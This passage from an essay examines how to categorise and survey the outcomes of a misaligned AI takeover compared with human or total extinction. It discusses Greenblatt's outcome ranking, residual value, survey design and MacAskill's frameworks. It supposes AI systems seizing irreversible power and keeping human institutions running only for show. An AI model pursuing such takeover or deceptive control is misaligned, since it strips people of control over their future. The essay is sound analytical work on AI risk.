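Greenblatt also gave a rough ranking of outcomes that cuts across the categories. He placed human control at the top, even under a dictator. Next came human extinction with other primates surviving, because they might evolve a new civilization, and then the destruction of all life on Earth. He ranked a misaligned takeover below that because aliens might otherwise use the resources that Earth's civilization would have used, and they might share our preferences more than the AI did. If there were no aliens to use those resources,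 he ranked an empty universe below the takeover. He described a scenario in which aliens had about a 50% chance of being able to settle most of the space in question. On the scale used here, his ranking makes the residual value of a typical takeover negative if aliens are likely enough to use the resources, even though the AI creates no great suffering.

Another participant questioned the choice between preventing extinction and improving the future if we survive, because the same work may do the most for both. Preventing takeover is the obvious example, much as avoiding a car crash protects people from both death and lasting injury. The participant suggested asking whether reducing the chance of extinction is the work that most increases the value of the future. The organizers kept the original statement, partly because people were already writing essays about it. They proposed that anyone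 who wanted to vote on takeover should agree if most of the benefit of preventing it comes from avoiding extinction, and disagree if most comes from something else, such as more democratic control of the future.

Under this rule, voters provide the information that surveys leave out. Greenblatt's guess implies that a third of the long-run benefit of preventing takeover comes from avoiding extinction, if "extinction" means human extinction and all takeovers lose the same amount of value. If "extinction" means total extinction, almost none of the benefit comes from avoiding it.

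### Saying "extinction" and meaning it

Following Cotton-Barratt and Ord's advice to say "extinction risk" when one means extinction would prevent headlines like Gizmodo's and make many estimates easier to check. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) shows that the term, used strictly, requires that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remain. A population too small to reproduce isn't extinct yet, and the collapse of civilization isn't enough. Since people live all over the world and depend on modern infrastructure to different degrees, an AI that destroyed global institutions would still need another way to kill the survivors.

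The drawback is that the narrower number, the chance of extinction, can make AI look less important than it is. If the chance of takeover is 10% and, as Greenblatt guesses, one in three takeovers leads to extinction, the chance of extinction through takeover is 3.3%. The other 6.7% could all be futures like Case 3, where 95% of the value is gone. A government that planned only for extinction would ignore them. Speakers would also need to specify whether they mean human or total extinction, because in Case 4 humans go extinct but a lot of value remains.

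### Separate numbers for takeover, deaths and value

A forecaster could avoid these problems by giving the probability of takeover, the number of deaths expected if it happens, and the average residual value. Two people might agree on a 10% chance of takeover while one expects a residual value of 0 and the other expects 0.8. Their expected losses would be 0.10 and 0.02, but no survey question about extinction or disempowerment would let researchers see that difference.

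AI Impacts could test part of this without lengthening its questionnaire. It already assigns versions of a question at random, so it could ask some respondents only about human extinction and others only about permanent disempowerment that leaves humans alive. The main drawback is that fewer people would answer the original question, whose nearly unchanged wording allows comparisons between years. If some respondents still got that question, those comparisons would remain possible, though with more random variation.

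Residual value is harder to survey. Machine learning researchers have no special knowledge of whether a civilization of happy machines is as good as a human one, and their answers would combine predictions about AI with moral views. A totalist and someone with a person-affecting view could expect the same future in Case 4 but give very different numbers, and the average would represent neither view. It would be more useful to ask what future respondents expect, such as whether the AI's civilization would contain conscious beings and whether those beings' lives would go well, and let readers assign the values.

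More numbers also allow more false precision. AI Impacts describes even its respondents' answers to the single question as rough estimates, and nobody has a track record of predicting what happens after an AI takeover. But leaving out residual value doesn't remove the uncertainty, and usually amounts to treating that value as 0.

### Surviving and flourishing

In a 2025 series of essays on "better futures", MacAskill offered a simpler split, in which the expected value of the future is the product of two factors. Surviving is the probability that we avoid a near-total loss of value this century. Flourishing is the value of the future if we do avoid one, as a fraction of the best we could feasibly achieve. In his illustration, Surviving is 80% and Flourishing is 10%, so the product is 0.08. Raising Surviving to 100% would add 0.02, while raising Flourishing to 100% would add 0.72, or 36 times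 as much.

"Surviving" here refers to how much value is kept, not to whether anyone stays alive, so an AI takeover can count as surviving or as failing to survive. Case 2 is a failure to survive, and so is Case 3 if a loss of 95% is near-total, even though Case 3 still has humans in it. Case 4 counts as survival with poor flourishing, although every human is dead. In the forum debate, almost every takeover counted as surviving, because the existence of an intelligent AI was enough. A person who moves between the two discussions therefore has to reclassify Case 3, even though both use the word "surviving".

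The split works well for its main purpose, showing how much could be wrong with a future that avoids catastrophe, but it is less suitable for comparing takeover with extinction. Multiplying the two factors gives a failure to survive a value of 0, so Case 5 looks no worse than the pandemic. Turning Case 5 into Case 2 would leave both factors unchanged.

### Asking who is in control

During the debate, MacAskill suggested a finer division into four activities: ensuring that Earth-originating intelligent life has a future at all, making human-controlled futures more likely, making human-controlled futures better, and making AI-controlled futures better. He expected more interesting disagreement about which of these to prioritize than about extinction versus everything else.

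This vocabulary handles the five cases well. Preventing the pandemic in Case 1 ensures that there is a future. Preventing any of the takeovers makes human control more likely, and turning Case 5 into Case 2 makes an AI-controlled future better. Most other schemes leave out that last activity. People can say which activity a project belongs to without deciding whether an AI civilization is worth 0.4, although they do need a view about value to decide whether the project is worth funding.

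Its weakness is the line it draws between human and AI control. Control might pass to AI so gradually that nobody could say when it happened, or humans might remain formally in charge while following advice they couldn't evaluate. A dictator who used obedient AI to seize the world would also count as human control. Someone who cared only about raising the chance of human control could therefore welcome an outcome that Ord would call an existential catastrophe. MacAskill said the list wasn't exhaustive, and one could add a category for which humans hold power.

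### Describing events or judging them

Anyone making these proposals has to decide how far a category should depend on values. Greaves finds neither descriptive nor evaluative definitions of existential catastrophe clearly better for discussion. Her neutrality makes sense for a concept that philosophers and planners use for several purposes. The case for descriptive categories is stronger in surveys and forecasts, because an average is hard to interpret if respondents have different events in mind.

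A descriptive question doesn't have to be as narrow as FRI's. A forecaster could estimate the chance that by 2100 AI systems hold power that no human institution can take back, and then the chance that fewer than 5,000 humans are alive. Judges might still disagree about whether the first outcome had happened, especially if the AI kept human institutions running for show. But two forecasters could give the same answer even if one thought AI rule would be wonderful and the other thought it would be worthless, and they could debate that difference openly.
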